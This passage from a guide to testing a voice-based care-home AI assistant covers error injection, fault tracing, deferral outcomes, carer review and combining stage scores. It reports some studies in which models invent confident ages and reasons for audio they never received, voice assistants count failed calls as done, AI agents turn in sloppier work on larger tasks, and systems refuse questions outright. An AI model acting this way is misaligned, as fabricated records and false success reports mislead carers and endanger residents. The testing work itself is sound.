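Substitution explains failures that have already happened. Error injection measures how much harm a particular error does, including an error too rare to appear often in a test. The tester plants it in cases that the pipeline handles correctly:

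1. Choose notes for which the pipeline gives the right final result.
2. Change one fact in the output of one stage, such as "fifteen" to "fifty" in the transcript. Check that the rest of the note still means the same.
3. Make a second copy with a harmless edit in the same place, such as "has had" for "had".
4. Run both copies through all the later stages.
5. At each hand-off, record whether the planted error is still there. At the end, record whether the result is wrong.
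6. Subtract the failure rate of the harmless copies from that of the copies with the error.

The harmless copies are needed because a language model may change its answer after any change to its input, or for no apparent reason. If N cases start out right, the excess failure rate is

(wrong results with the planted error − wrong results with the harmless edit) / N

Jiang and colleagues planted errors in a version of their assistant that used a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. For errors in the records, the control was a harmless edit, usually reversing the order of the sentences. For the distracting records, the control was moving unrelated records to the top.

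| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record states a wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| A record omits the fact | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Two distracting records move to the top of the search results | 320 | 8% | 8% |
| The right records drop out of the search results | 289 | 45% | No control |

Of the wrong answers that followed a planted wrong value, 97% quoted the altered record as evidence. Showing carers the source of an answer therefore does little to protect them from errors in the stored records. If a carer asks where "fifty millilitres" came from, the assistant can show her the altered record containing that amount.

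Without the control, a tester would conclude from the third row that distracting records caused 8% of the answers to fail, when they had no measurable effect. In a further check on 267 wrong answers, restoring only the planted fact corrected 209, while 55 were chance changes or also appeared after the harmless edit, and 3 stayed wrong. Without the control, a tester would have wrongly blamed the planted error for those 55, about a fifth of the failures.

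The harm depended heavily on whether the assistant had the fact from another source. When it didn't, a wrong value led to wrong answers in 71% of 75 cases, compared with 3% in the control condition. When other records or images still supported the right answer, the rate was 12% of 58 cases, compared with 2% in the control condition. Across both groups, 80% of the planted wrong values were still in memory at the end of the conversation. Many were hidden errors, which could cause a wrong answer if someone asked a different question or deleted the correct record. In a care home, a dose usually appears in only one note, so 71% is probably the better guide to the risk there.

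These rates can't be multiplied by the shares of failures found through substitution, because the two experiments used different models. Jiang and colleagues also planted one error at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse the results would be if two records contained the same error, as when a carer repeats a misheard dose in a second note.

### Why the first visible fault can mislead

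Suppose a user asks for a reminder at two o'clock and it never sounds. The first alert in the log comes from the scheduler, which correctly rejected an entry with no time. The error began earlier, when the speech recogniser dropped "at two" from the end of the sentence, and nothing in the log marked the shortened sentence as faulty.

Looking for the earliest difference from the reference outputs can also point to the wrong stage. Suppose the recogniser drops the "to" from "remind me to check on her", which is harmless, and the parser wrongly sets the reminder for two in the morning. The recogniser's output is the first to differ, but correcting it wouldn't change the reminder.

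Language models asked where an error began tend to choose the stage where it surfaced. In an early version of their method, Jiang and colleagues gave a model the whole log and told it that its answer was wrong. The model identified the answer stage as the source of 74% of 215 failures. Acting on its diagnoses repaired 32% of the failures on questions that weren't yes-or-no, while telling it to answer again step by step repaired 31%.

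Counting how often each stage is the first to fail is still a useful way to decide where to look. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on scientific data analysis, does this for 936 failed runs. The first failure was in selecting or transforming the data in 48.2% of runs, and in the charts, written claims or source records in only 9.8%. *SCIRIGOR* describes these first-failure labels as signs of failure rather than unique causal explanations.

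A tester needs a rule for judging the stages that come after an error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), another test of data analysis, uses the label "cascade error" for an otherwise sound step that starts from a wrong result, but only if correcting that result would probably correct the answer. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which marks models' reasoning about audio recordings, accepts a step that only restates an earlier error. A step that uses the error to reach a conclusion is marked wrong but keeps the original error's type. Under that rule, an assistant that heard "fifty" and then advised against another dose would have a recognition error, not a reasoning error. The tester can then count each error once, at the stage where it began.

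### Measuring errors and repairing them

MemDoctor is also the name of a repair method, whose success rate is separate from the measurements above. After answering, the model checks whether the retrieved records contain the facts needed for the answer, then whether other records do, then whether an earlier version of a record did. If none does, it treats the fact as never having been stored correctly and rewrites the record from the original conversation. The model is not told whether its answer was right.

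The method corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. Accuracy on questions that the assistant should decline fell from 92.9% to 88.6%. For a care home, this loss outweighs the overall gain because declining is often the safe response.

The repair method was weakest against wrong values, the kind of error that matters most here. When a wrong value was planted, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases unless someone told it that the answer was wrong. Comparing the versions of a record can't reveal a mistake if they all contain the same wrong value, such as 50 ml. The tracing of the 394 failures doesn't have this weakness, because it relied on correct outputs that weren't available to the repair method.

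### Misheard names in multi-step retrieval

Some retrieval systems search several times, using what they find to write the next query. A later search might correct the effect of a misheard word or make it worse. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao tested this with 1,000 questions from each of three collections, all requiring facts from more than one document. Synthetic voices with four English accents read the questions aloud, and Whisper transcribed them. GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers, so only the transcripts and the search method varied.

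The simple method ran one embedding search. Bao then added a graph linking documents that mention the same names, up to three rounds of follow-up searches, or both. The table gives the results for the HotpotQA collection as F1 scores, which here measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The speech column is for the Nigerian-accented voice, which had the most transcription errors.

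| Search method | Correct text | Speech | Gap | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.104 | 17% |
| With follow-up searches | 0.638 | 0.523 | 0.115 | 18% |
| With graph | 0.711 | 0.595 | 0.116 | 16% |
| With both | 0.730 | 0.588 | 0.142 | 19% |

Bao concludes that complex retrieval amplifies transcription errors, but the amplification is small when the loss is measured as a share of the score on correct text. Bao defines amplification as a larger gap, and in one collection the gap grew from 0.104 for the simplest method to 0.142 for the most complex. The most complex method had the largest gap in all three collections, but it also scored higher on correct text. As a share of that score, the loss in the first collection was 17% for the simplest method and 19% for the most complex. In the other two collections, it was 29% against 30%, and 15% against 19%.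 By this measure, adding the graph alone to HotpotQA produced no amplification.

For a care home, the scores on speech matter more. The most complex method still beat the simple one on speech, by 0.588 to 0.513, although the graph alone did slightly better. Choosing the simple method for its smaller gap would mean more wrong answers.

Misheard names seem to cause many of the failures that speech input introduces. Bao looked at the questions that each method answered correctly from text but not from speech. Across the four methods and four accents, the recogniser had garbled a name in 67% to 82% of these questions on HotpotQA, and in 87% to 96% on a collection whose questions depend more on names. These shares don't prove that the names caused the failures, because the recogniser may also have garbled names in many questions that were still answered correctly. A tester could check by correcting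 only the names in the transcripts and running the questions again, which is oracle substitution applied to a single field.

A follow-up search can make the effect of a transcription error worse. One question compared two films, including *Hanuman Patal Vijay*, which Whisper transcribed from the Nigerian-accented voice as "Honourable Peter Vijay". The graph method used the surviving word "Vijay" to find the right part of the collection and got half marks. When Bao added follow-up searches, the system searched for "Honourable Peter Vijay", lost the useful clue and scored zero. With the American voice, only one letter was wrong, "Patil" for "Patal", but this still lowered the score of both methods that used follow-up searches, while the other two answered perfectly.

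Follow-up searches aren't always harmful. On HotpotQA, one extra round slightly narrowed the simple method's gap, from 0.104 to 0.096, apparently because the first results sometimes contained the correct name. But the gap widened to 0.115 by the third round.

Each accent had only one synthetic voice, so the results don't show how the systems would perform for Nigerian speakers in general. Bao checked real Nigerian-accented speech for transcription errors but didn't run it through the search. Bao also retested one collection with a different recogniser, which got 28% of words wrong instead of 17%, and the ranking of the four methods by gap size stayed the same.

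### Tracing faults without reference outputs

A home that wants to test on thousands of real notes can't write reference outputs for all of them. SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza's fault-tracing method, instead checks whether each component behaves consistently. The tester alters an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then compares the outputs before and after. Software testers call this expected match a metamorphic relation. For the care assistant, adding the sound of a trolley to a recording shouldn't change the parsed dose.

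Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. One network detects objects such as signals and speed signs, and five others classify what it finds, for example by reading the limit on a speed sign. They added simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to images of railway tracks. The detector passed only if every object it reported in the altered image was also in its output for the original image, in nearly the same position and with the same label. A classifier passed if its label didn't change.

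The run as a whole fails if any component breaks one of its checks. A component's failure contribution is the share of failed runs in which it broke a check:

FC = failed runs in which the component broke a check / all failed runs

A component's share of the blame is its FC divided by the sum of all the FCs. Suppose 50 runs of the care assistant fail, and the recogniser fails a check in 40 of them, the parser in 20 and the search in 5. Their FCs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, so their shares are about 62%, 31% and 8%.

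The parser may not be responsible for any of that 31%. If the trolley noise changed "fifteen" to "fifty" in the transcript, the parsed dose changed too, and the parser failed its check even though it parsed the transcript correctly. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against blaming the first component that fails, since an earlier one may have introduced an error that its own checks were too weak to detect. They also acknowledge that their scores show correlation rather than cause. To test for cause, the tester can give the parser the transcript made without the noise and see whether the fault remains.

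In the rail system, the detector had the highest score under all ten reported disturbances. In fog it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The scores should add up to 1 for each disturbance, but they add up to 0.25 for one kind of image noise and 1.05 for brightness, so they can't be shares of blame as defined. The ranking is more believable, but it is also biased. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and the procedure counts that against the classifier as well.

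Consistency checks also miss errors that don't change. A recogniser that wrongly writes "fifty" both with and without the trolley noise passes every time. The checks can't show that a dose is right, but they are good for finding which stage is sensitive to noise or wording, and for choosing cases that deserve a reference output.

An older method instead measures how much each step matters to the pipeline's overall accuracy. Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, studied image-classification pipelines with several possible algorithms for each step. They tried each algorithm in turn, tuned the rest of the pipeline around it, and compared the average error with that of the best pipeline. They also substituted basic benchmark algorithms at the steps to separate the error a step creates from the error it passes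 along. This can help a supplier decide whether to invest in a better recogniser or a better parser, but it doesn't explain individual errors such as Mrs Patel's wrong dose.

### Errors that don't come from earlier stages

A stage can do worse inside a pipeline than it does alone, even when its input is perfect. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the software for a seven-stage analysis of fruit-fly videos, from tracking the flies to a statistical test of whether activating certain neurons changes how they walk. The agents built several stages well when each was a separate task, but no agent that had to build the whole pipeline got the final test right.

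Body tracking seemed the most likely source of error, because every agent failed at it even as a separate task. The table shows how the final stage scored when Horstmann and colleagues replaced its inputs with correct ones. A score of 1 is a pass, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Condition | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage as a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |
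| Whole pipeline built by the agent | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Whole pipeline, with correct body tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Whole pipeline, with correct output from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Supplying correct body tracking barely improved the score, because the stages between it and the final test were faulty too. Supplying correct output from all the earlier stages restored most of the score. A tester who had replaced only the stage they most suspected might have concluded that the inputs weren't the problem.

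But passed-on errors don't explain why those intermediate stages were faulty. Three of them got worse in the full pipeline even though their scoring didn't depend on earlier output. In one, which locates points on each fly's body, Claude Code's score fell from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25. The agents seem to have taken less care when they had more to do. They used simpler methods, and nearly half the model files they submitted for two stages didn't follow the required format.

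The exact scores are uncertain because there were only three runs per condition, and newer agents may perform better. The result is still a concern for a care assistant in which one language model parses notes, sets reminders and answers questions under one long set of instructions. Testing its parsing with short, parsing-only instructions could produce too high a score, so the tester should use the instructions that the product will use.

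A stage can also make mistakes because the information it needs was missing from the start. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used a chain of language-model steps to split peer reviews of scientific papers into single opinions, sort and group them, and judge which were mistaken.

In human checks on 50 papers, the grouping of opinions was right 93% of the time, but judgments on disputes between a reviewer and an author were right only 67% of the time, and only 50% for rejected papers. The model had to settle these disputes from the editor's overall summary, which often didn't discuss the disputed point in detail. Better grouping wouldn't supply the missing explanation, just as a better speech recogniser wouldn't help when a carer hasn't said which Mrs Ali she means.

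## Testing the whole pipeline, including when it declines to act

Tracing a fault to one stage helps a supplier repair it, but a home deciding whether to use the assistant also needs to know how often the whole pipeline fails and how often it stops to ask. End-to-end tests can measure both.

### Four outcomes to count

Suppose a carer says, "Remind me to give Amina Ali fifteen milligrams of codeine at two this afternoon." The test can end in four ways:

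| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right action | The reminder sounds at 14:00 with the right resident, medicine and dose |
| Safe deferral | The recogniser wrote "fifty", and the assistant asks the carer to repeat the dose |
| Needless deferral | The assistant has every detail right but asks anyway |
| Unsafe failure | The reminder gives the dose as 50 mg, or it never sounds and nobody learns why |

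To tell a safe deferral from a needless one, the tester needs a log of what the assistant would have done if it hadn't asked. The question was justified if that action was wrong or the carer had left out something essential; otherwise it was needless. When the reference output is "ask" and the assistant guesses correctly, the tester should still count an unsafe failure, since the next guess may be wrong. If a note contains both a record and a reminder, the tester assigns an outcome to each.

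As with rejected audio, declining to act is safe only if the carer knows the system has done so. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that discards speech unless it detects with high confidence that someone is addressing the device. In the developer's own tests, the audio-only version let through 83% of the speech meant for the device. If a reminder were in the other 17% and the device stayed silent, the failure would be unsafe.

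The tester has to check what the assistant did as well as what it said. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers rang 14 voice assistants about energy bills. They considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) had failed. A caller who is told that a payment has gone through can't see whether the right amount is in the account. In a care home, the tester should look at the database and the calendar before marking a case as right.

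A system can pass some safety checks by doing nothing. In 99.0% of calls, the assistants in that test obeyed the rule against opening an account before verifying the caller, but they made the required account changes in only 54.8%.

### Why accuracy can't choose the threshold

In this invented example, the assistant asks a question whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and the tester runs the same 1,000 requests at two thresholds. The assistant's intended action is right for 900 requests and wrong for 100.

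| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 880 | 800 |
| Safe deferral | 60 | 90 |
| Needless deferral | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe failure | 40 | 10 |

Which threshold is more accurate depends on how accuracy is defined. With the low threshold, a larger share of all requests end in the right action (88% versus 80%), and it also scores higher when safe deferrals count as correct (94% versus 89%). With the high threshold, a larger share of completed actions are right (98.8% versus 95.7%). None of these figures reflects how much worse a wrong dose is than an unwanted question.

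With the high threshold, the system has 30 fewer unsafe failures but asks 190 questions instead of 80. The high threshold is therefore better if one unsafe failure is worse than about 3.7 extra questions (110/30), as it surely is for medication. But it still leaves 10 unsafe failures in 1,000, ten times the allowance suggested for Mrs Ali's reminders, so neither setting would meet that allowance. The calculation also assumes that carers answer every question correctly, but more than half of the questions at the high threshold are needless, which may teach carers to say "yes" without listening.

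### Delay, downtime and difficult conditions

A reminder that sounds at three o'clock instead of two may be as bad as none. Each kind of request needs a deadline, and the tester should count a late action as an unsafe failure. Slow replies can also cause problems. A carer who hears nothing for five seconds may repeat the note and create a duplicate, or walk away before the assistant asks its question. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the median reply time ranged from 1.6 to 5.3 seconds. The median doesn't show how long the slowest replies take, so the tester should also report the time within which 95% of replies arrive.

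Faster replies can mean lower accuracy. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice assistants on 213 customer-service and workplace tasks. Among the seven built as pipelines, the three most accurate took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, such as a database lookup. Two of the less accurate pipelines took less than 2.7 seconds.

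The results should also include downtime. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. If a home sets 60 reminders a day, spread evenly, about 9 of the month's 1,800 will fall due while the service is down. If those reminders don't sound, downtime alone causes five unsafe failures per thousand reminders. The tester should cut the network, stop each stage in turn and restart the device. Each time, the device should announce the fault, alert a person to any reminders that are due, and mark overdue reminders as late when it recovers.

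One run per case isn't enough, because the same assistant can pass a test and fail it the next time. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every task five times. The most accurate assistant passed the accuracy checks in 50% of runs and at least once on 81% of the tasks, but its average chance of passing five times in a row was only 22%. The last figure matters most for a carer who sets the same reminder every day.

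Test runs should include a television playing in the room. Across the 14 assistants in Meyer and colleagues' study, the share of calls completed correctly fell from 38.7% in quiet conditions to 8.6% with a television on. Some of the assistants answered the broadcast or cut off their own replies.

### Failures that raised no alarm

Online services may estimate users' ages to decide which protections apply to them. In a November 2026 study, Stewart and colleagues played recordings of American children to three language models that accept audio. They asked the models whether each speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. The recordings came from two collections, one of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and one of 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11, so any answer of "over 13" was wrong.

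One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated the younger group's average age at 36.8, when the true average was 7.4. The error came from a client library, the software that packages a recording and sends it to the provider. The library encoded the audio as text characters twice instead of once, so the model received an unreadable string. The model still gave confident, properly formatted ages for 70 of 84 clips, with explanations that described the children as having mature adult voices. After the library was updated, the model's estimate for one seven-year-old changed from 48 to 7.

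Stewart and colleagues spent months testing other explanations by matching sample rates and adding and removing noise, but the audio in every experiment went through the same faulty library. Capturing the outgoing data revealed the cause. One recording took up 472,080 characters instead of 354,060, exactly a third more, which is what an extra round of this encoding adds.

In May 2026, during data collection, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had refused to answer the over-13 question for 94% of the younger children's scripted clips, though it answered most questions about 30-second clips from the other collection. The new model refused all 924 over-13 questions and all 924 over-18 questions. When asked for an age, it sometimes offered to help and requested the clip that Stewart and colleagues had already sent. They couldn't rule out that some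 other fault had kept the audio from reaching the model.

The models also gave contradictory answers. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model answered that a child was not over 13 but was over 18. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of the clips in one set, but gave an age above 13 for only 8.9% of them.

None of these failures produced a warning, an error code or a change in the output's format. A care assistant could fail the same way, storing a complete, plausible record of audio that the model never received. Testers can catch this by sending a few fixed recordings through the live pipeline every day and comparing the resulting records with the known answers. One recording should be unintelligible noise, because any tidy record the assistant produces from it must be fabricated.

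Asking two related questions also helps. When Stewart and colleagues counted a speaker as over 13 only if the yes-or-no answer and the estimated age agreed, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve audio tests. But users can try again, and with one model 23.6% of the children still passed as over 13 at least once in three attempts.

### How refusals change the score

Non-answers affected the score most for GPT-4o Audio Preview on the older children's six-second clips, among the tests in which a model gave usable answers. Of 750 attempts at the over-13 question, 259 produced a usable answer, and 110 of those were wrong. The other 491 were 166 refusals, 284 technical errors and 41 unclear replies.

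| Treatment of the 491 non-answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110/259 | 42.5% |
| Count them as "child" | 110/750 | 14.7% |
| Count them as "adult" | (110 + 491)/750 | 80.1% |

The rule for counting missing answers should match what the product does with them. If the product applies children's protections, the relevant rate is 14.7%. If it treats the user as an adult, the rate is 80.1%. For gpt-audio, which never answered the question, the rate is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Readers can't interpret one of these rates without knowing which rule produced it, so a report should state the rule. It should also list refusals and technical errors separately, because they need different fixes.

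A care assistant has no default as safe as "child". If the parser refuses to process a medication note, the patient may miss a dose. A refusal or technical error should therefore count as a deferral only if the carer learns of it in time to act. Otherwise, it should count as an unsafe failure.

The age study also had no adult speakers, so a model that always answered "no" would have got a perfect score.

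### Testing the person who confirms

A read-back protects Mrs Ali only if the carer notices when it's wrong. The carer is in effect another component, with two error rates: the share of wrong read-backs she accepts and the share of right ones she rejects. The home can measure both with planted errors:

1. Use a training copy of the assistant with invented residents, so that a missed error can't hurt anyone.
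2. Tell the carers that some read-backs may be wrong, but not which ones or how many.
3. Give them realistic situations and other work to do at the same time.
4. Alter a small share of the read-backs. Include similar-sounding doses, the other Mrs Ali, a dropped "not" and a missing reminder.
5. Record what the carers accept and reject, separately for each type of error.
6. Repeat the test after a few months, when the device is no longer new.

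Planted errors tend to be more common than real ones, which may keep people unusually alert. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* acknowledges this higher error rate in its own test sets. A home could alter one read-back in twenty. At that rate, 20 carers who each heard 40 read-backs would hear 40 planted errors in total. If they missed 8, the miss rate would be 20%, with a Wilson interval from about 10% to 35%.

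If 2% of read-backs are wrong and carers accept a fifth of those, 0.4% of reminders will still be wrong, four times the allowance. Both rates should be for the same type of error. Recognisers can easily mishear "fifteen" as "fifty", and carers can easily miss the mistake, so average rates could make the read-back look more protective than it is.

Published rates at which human reviewers catch AI errors vary widely. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Even so, 75% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

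*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test of automation bias in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

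Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* found that cardiologists usually spotted details the model had made up, and made fewer errors overall with its help. But people reviewing a written document can go back and compare details, while a carer may hear the read-back only once.

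How much people check probably matters more than whether they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that looked for one planted wrong figure in each financial draft. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the original accounts, 48% with three look-ups and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but showing the chart entry beside the new reminder on screen would at least give the carer something to check against.

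Omissions may be harder for her to notice, because she has to remember what the read-back left out. In one of the human results that Fox and colleagues collected for comparison with their automated graders, clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions, even with the source document beside them.

Clinical scribes rely on the same safeguard, since a clinician signs each note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. These were drafts, so the figure measures what a signing clinician would have to catch, not what gets through. On a sample of the notes, the rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied. The paper also cites a supplier's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer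 found them in 24.4%. Errors missed by the clinicians and false alarms from the automated reviewer could both contribute to that gap.

Hospitals that use scribes seldom measure how well clinicians review the notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that published deployment studies track time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors or review the notes at all. The amount of text clinicians change is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show whether they fixed the errors that mattered. In a pilot described in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, doctors edited a median of 9% of the text. Of the 356 notes they assessed, 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

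### What to test again after a change

A change to one stage can affect every later stage, so the tester should retest the changed stage, run the later stages on its new output, and then repeat the end-to-end test.

| What changed | Tests to repeat, besides the end-to-end test |
|---|---|
| Microphone or recogniser | Critical fields for each accent and room, silence, confidence thresholds, parsing of the new transcripts |
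| Parser or its instructions | Fields on reference and real transcripts, times, negation, missed and spurious reminders |
| Database or memory software | All six storage tests, and searches for records made before the change |
| Search method or index | Planted critical records, including old ones, and answers built on the new results |
| Answering model | Answers with the right records supplied, and with them removed |
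| Wording or voice of the read-back | Planted errors with carers |
| Client library or provider's endpoint | Data sent and received, fixed recordings, refusals, technical errors and delay |

Confidence thresholds need particular care when the recogniser is replaced, because a score of 0.6 from the new one may not mean the same as 0.6 from the old one. The assistant could start checking with the user far too often or hardly ever.

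Testers who run the old and new versions on the same saved recordings can see which individual cases got worse, which they can miss if they compare only averages. Suppose the new version fixes 15 of 500 cases and breaks 12 that used to work. The average improves slightly, but the tester has 12 new failures to inspect, one of which may be a wrong dose.

The home may not know that anything has changed. None of the three scribes in *One note in three* had a version identifier, so Fox and colleagues could give only the dates of their tests. For this reason, Stewart and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on a schedule. A home should also ask its supplier for notice of changes, and keep running the daily fixed recordings in case the supplier doesn't give it.

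### When one model replaces several stages

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio. If it replaces the recogniser, the parser and the answering model, the tester loses the transcript between them. But *VAmoS Bench* (2026) notes that separate services may still handle tools and coordination. If the model has to call a database to save a note, the tester can score the resident, dose and time in that call like a parser's output. The storage tests stay the same, as do the retrieval tests if the search remains separate.

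The tester can no longer measure recognition errors directly, but can present the same request as the original recording, in a clear synthetic voice, and as text if the model accepts it. If only the original recording fails, the model probably has trouble with that speaker or room. For spoken answers, Bogavelli and colleagues transcribe the model's audio and separately check that it pronounced details such as names, codes and amounts correctly. In a care home, a person should listen to the spoken doses, because the transcription software used for checking can also confuse "fifteen" with "fifty".

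Recent comparisons don't settle whether pipelines or speech-to-speech models are safer. In Bogavelli and colleagues' test, the best pipeline passed the accuracy checks in 50% of runs and the best speech-to-speech model in 47%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding a French accent and coffee-shop noise reduced the pipelines' task completion by 19 percentage points on average, but the speech-to-speech models' by no more than 5. Misheard details probably explain much of the pipelines' trouble, since accuracy in transcribing names, codes and similar details had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion across the seven pipelines.

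*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite under noise. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a Whisper-based pipeline by 2.0 points at classifying sentiment in clean speech, but trailed it by 5.6 points when background voices were as loud as the speaker. Billa used older models and short classification tasks, while Bogavelli and colleagues used live conversations, so a home can't assume either result will hold in its own rooms.

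Billa also compared speech models with pipelines that used the same underlying language model. When the speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In another task, both turned "mountie" into "Amante" and lost the clue that the question was about Canada. A speech model can therefore make the same transcription errors as a pipeline without producing a transcript where a tester could find them.

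In the more recent test by Meyer and colleagues, the four best assistants all used speech-to-speech models and completed between 37.9% and 44.7% of calls. This doesn't isolate the effect of using speech-to-speech models, because six of the eight assistants without them shared one small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Those six completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls, so the software around the model mattered a lot.

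Using a single model instead of a pipeline can bring a clearer gain in speed than in accuracy. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) reports an F1 score of 80.0 in 238 milliseconds for its single model, compared with 79.1 in 625 milliseconds for the most accurate pipeline it tested.

A home that chooses a speech-to-speech model can still run a separate recogniser beside it. If the recogniser outputs "fifteen" and the database call contains 50, the assistant should ask the carer to confirm the dose. This check won't catch an error that both models make, so the tester should count how often they agree on a wrong dose.

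## Combining stage-level and end-to-end measurements

Once testers have scored every stage, they can predict how often the whole pipeline should give the right result, then run an end-to-end test to measure how often it does. A gap between the two figures can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, but only if the testers calculated the prediction correctly.

### Multiplying the stage scores

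Suppose a carer dictates a note and a colleague asks about it later. Number the stages 1 for recognition, 2 for parsing, 3 for storage, and 4 for retrieval and answer. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all four are right:

Pr(all right) = Pr(1) × Pr(2 given 1) × Pr(3 given 1 and 2) × Pr(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If the four stages have success rates of 0.95, 0.98, 0.999 and 0.92, the product is about 0.856. Roughly one case in seven contains an error, although no stage fails more than 8% of the time.

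The chain rule holds even if the stages' errors are related, because each factor after the first covers only the cases in which every earlier stage was right. The difficulty lies in measuring those factors. The parser's 0.98 usually comes from a test on reference transcripts, and the tester can use it here only under three conditions:

- A transcript that annotators accept as right works as well for the parser as the reference transcript does.
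- The notes that the recogniser gets right are about as hard to parse as the notes in the parser's test.
- The parser runs with the same version, instructions and workload in both places.

When the second condition fails, the prediction is usually only slightly off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are long and rambling. The recogniser gets 98% of the short notes and 83% of the long ones right, or 95% overall. On reference transcripts, the parser gets 99.5% of the short notes and 92% of the long ones right, or 98% overall. Both stages are right for about 933 notes, while multiplying 0.95 by 0.98 predicts 931. The prediction is slightly too low because notes that are easy for one stage tend to be easy for the next.

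The tester should also check what was compared to produce each score. If the 0.92 came from comparing final answers with what carers had said, using the real output of the earlier stages, it is already an end-to-end score. Multiplying it by the other three scores would count the earlier stages' errors twice.

Some results come out right despite an earlier error, so the full prediction has another term:

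Pr(final result right) = Pr(all right) + Pr(final result right despite an error)

If a quarter of the 14.4% of cases with an error still end well, the prediction rises from 0.856 to 0.892. The tester should report the extra 0.036 separately, because some of those cases will have left a wrong row in the database.

### When nobody knows whether the errors overlap

Sometimes a supplier reports the share of all notes that each of the four stages handled correctly, without saying whether the stages failed on the same notes. Li (2026) points out in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* that separate rates don't determine how often everything works when the components' failures are related. The rates do set limits on how often all four stages handle a note correctly.

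In the worst case, no two errors ever fall on the same note. The failure rates then add up to 5% + 2% + 0.1% + 8% = 15.1%, which leaves 84.9% of notes free of error. In the best case, every error in the first three stages falls on a note that the last stage also gets wrong. Only 8% of notes then contain an error, so 92% are free of them. In general, if pᵢ is the rate for stage i,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ Pr(all right) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

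where a negative lower limit counts as zero. The product, 0.856, is close to the bottom of the range because unrelated errors seldom coincide when each is rare. A supplier who quotes 0.92 for the whole pipeline is assuming the best possible overlap.

### Why errors don't simply add up

Dehghani and colleagues describe their care-home prototype with a different formula, in which each stage Aᵢ produces its correct output plus an error εᵢ. The final output is a perfect pipeline's output plus the sum of these errors. They require the expected value of that sum, E, to stay below a limit, δ. They also add up the stages' processing times to get the total delay, which is reasonable for stages that run one after another.

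Adding the errors is much harder to justify. For two stages, their own definition of a stage gives

A₂(A₁(x) + ε₁) + ε₂

while the formula for the whole pipeline has

A₂(A₁(x)) + ε₁ + ε₂

A formula that combines stage-level errors gives the end-to-end error only if the second stage passes the first stage's error on unchanged. If the second stage corrects "Mrs Pattle" to "Mrs Patel", the error disappears, but the formula still includes it. If the second stage calculates the daily total for a medicine given four times a day, an error of 35 ml in a single dose becomes an error of 140 ml.

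Names cause a more basic problem, since the difference between "Patel" and "Khan" is not a number. Dose errors are numbers, but they can cancel. Suppose the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty" in half the notes and "fifty" into "fifteen" in the other half. Every dose is wrong, but the average error is zero, which satisfies any limit. Using absolute errors would prevent the cancelling, but it would still treat thirty-five errors of 1 ml as equal to one error of 35 ml.

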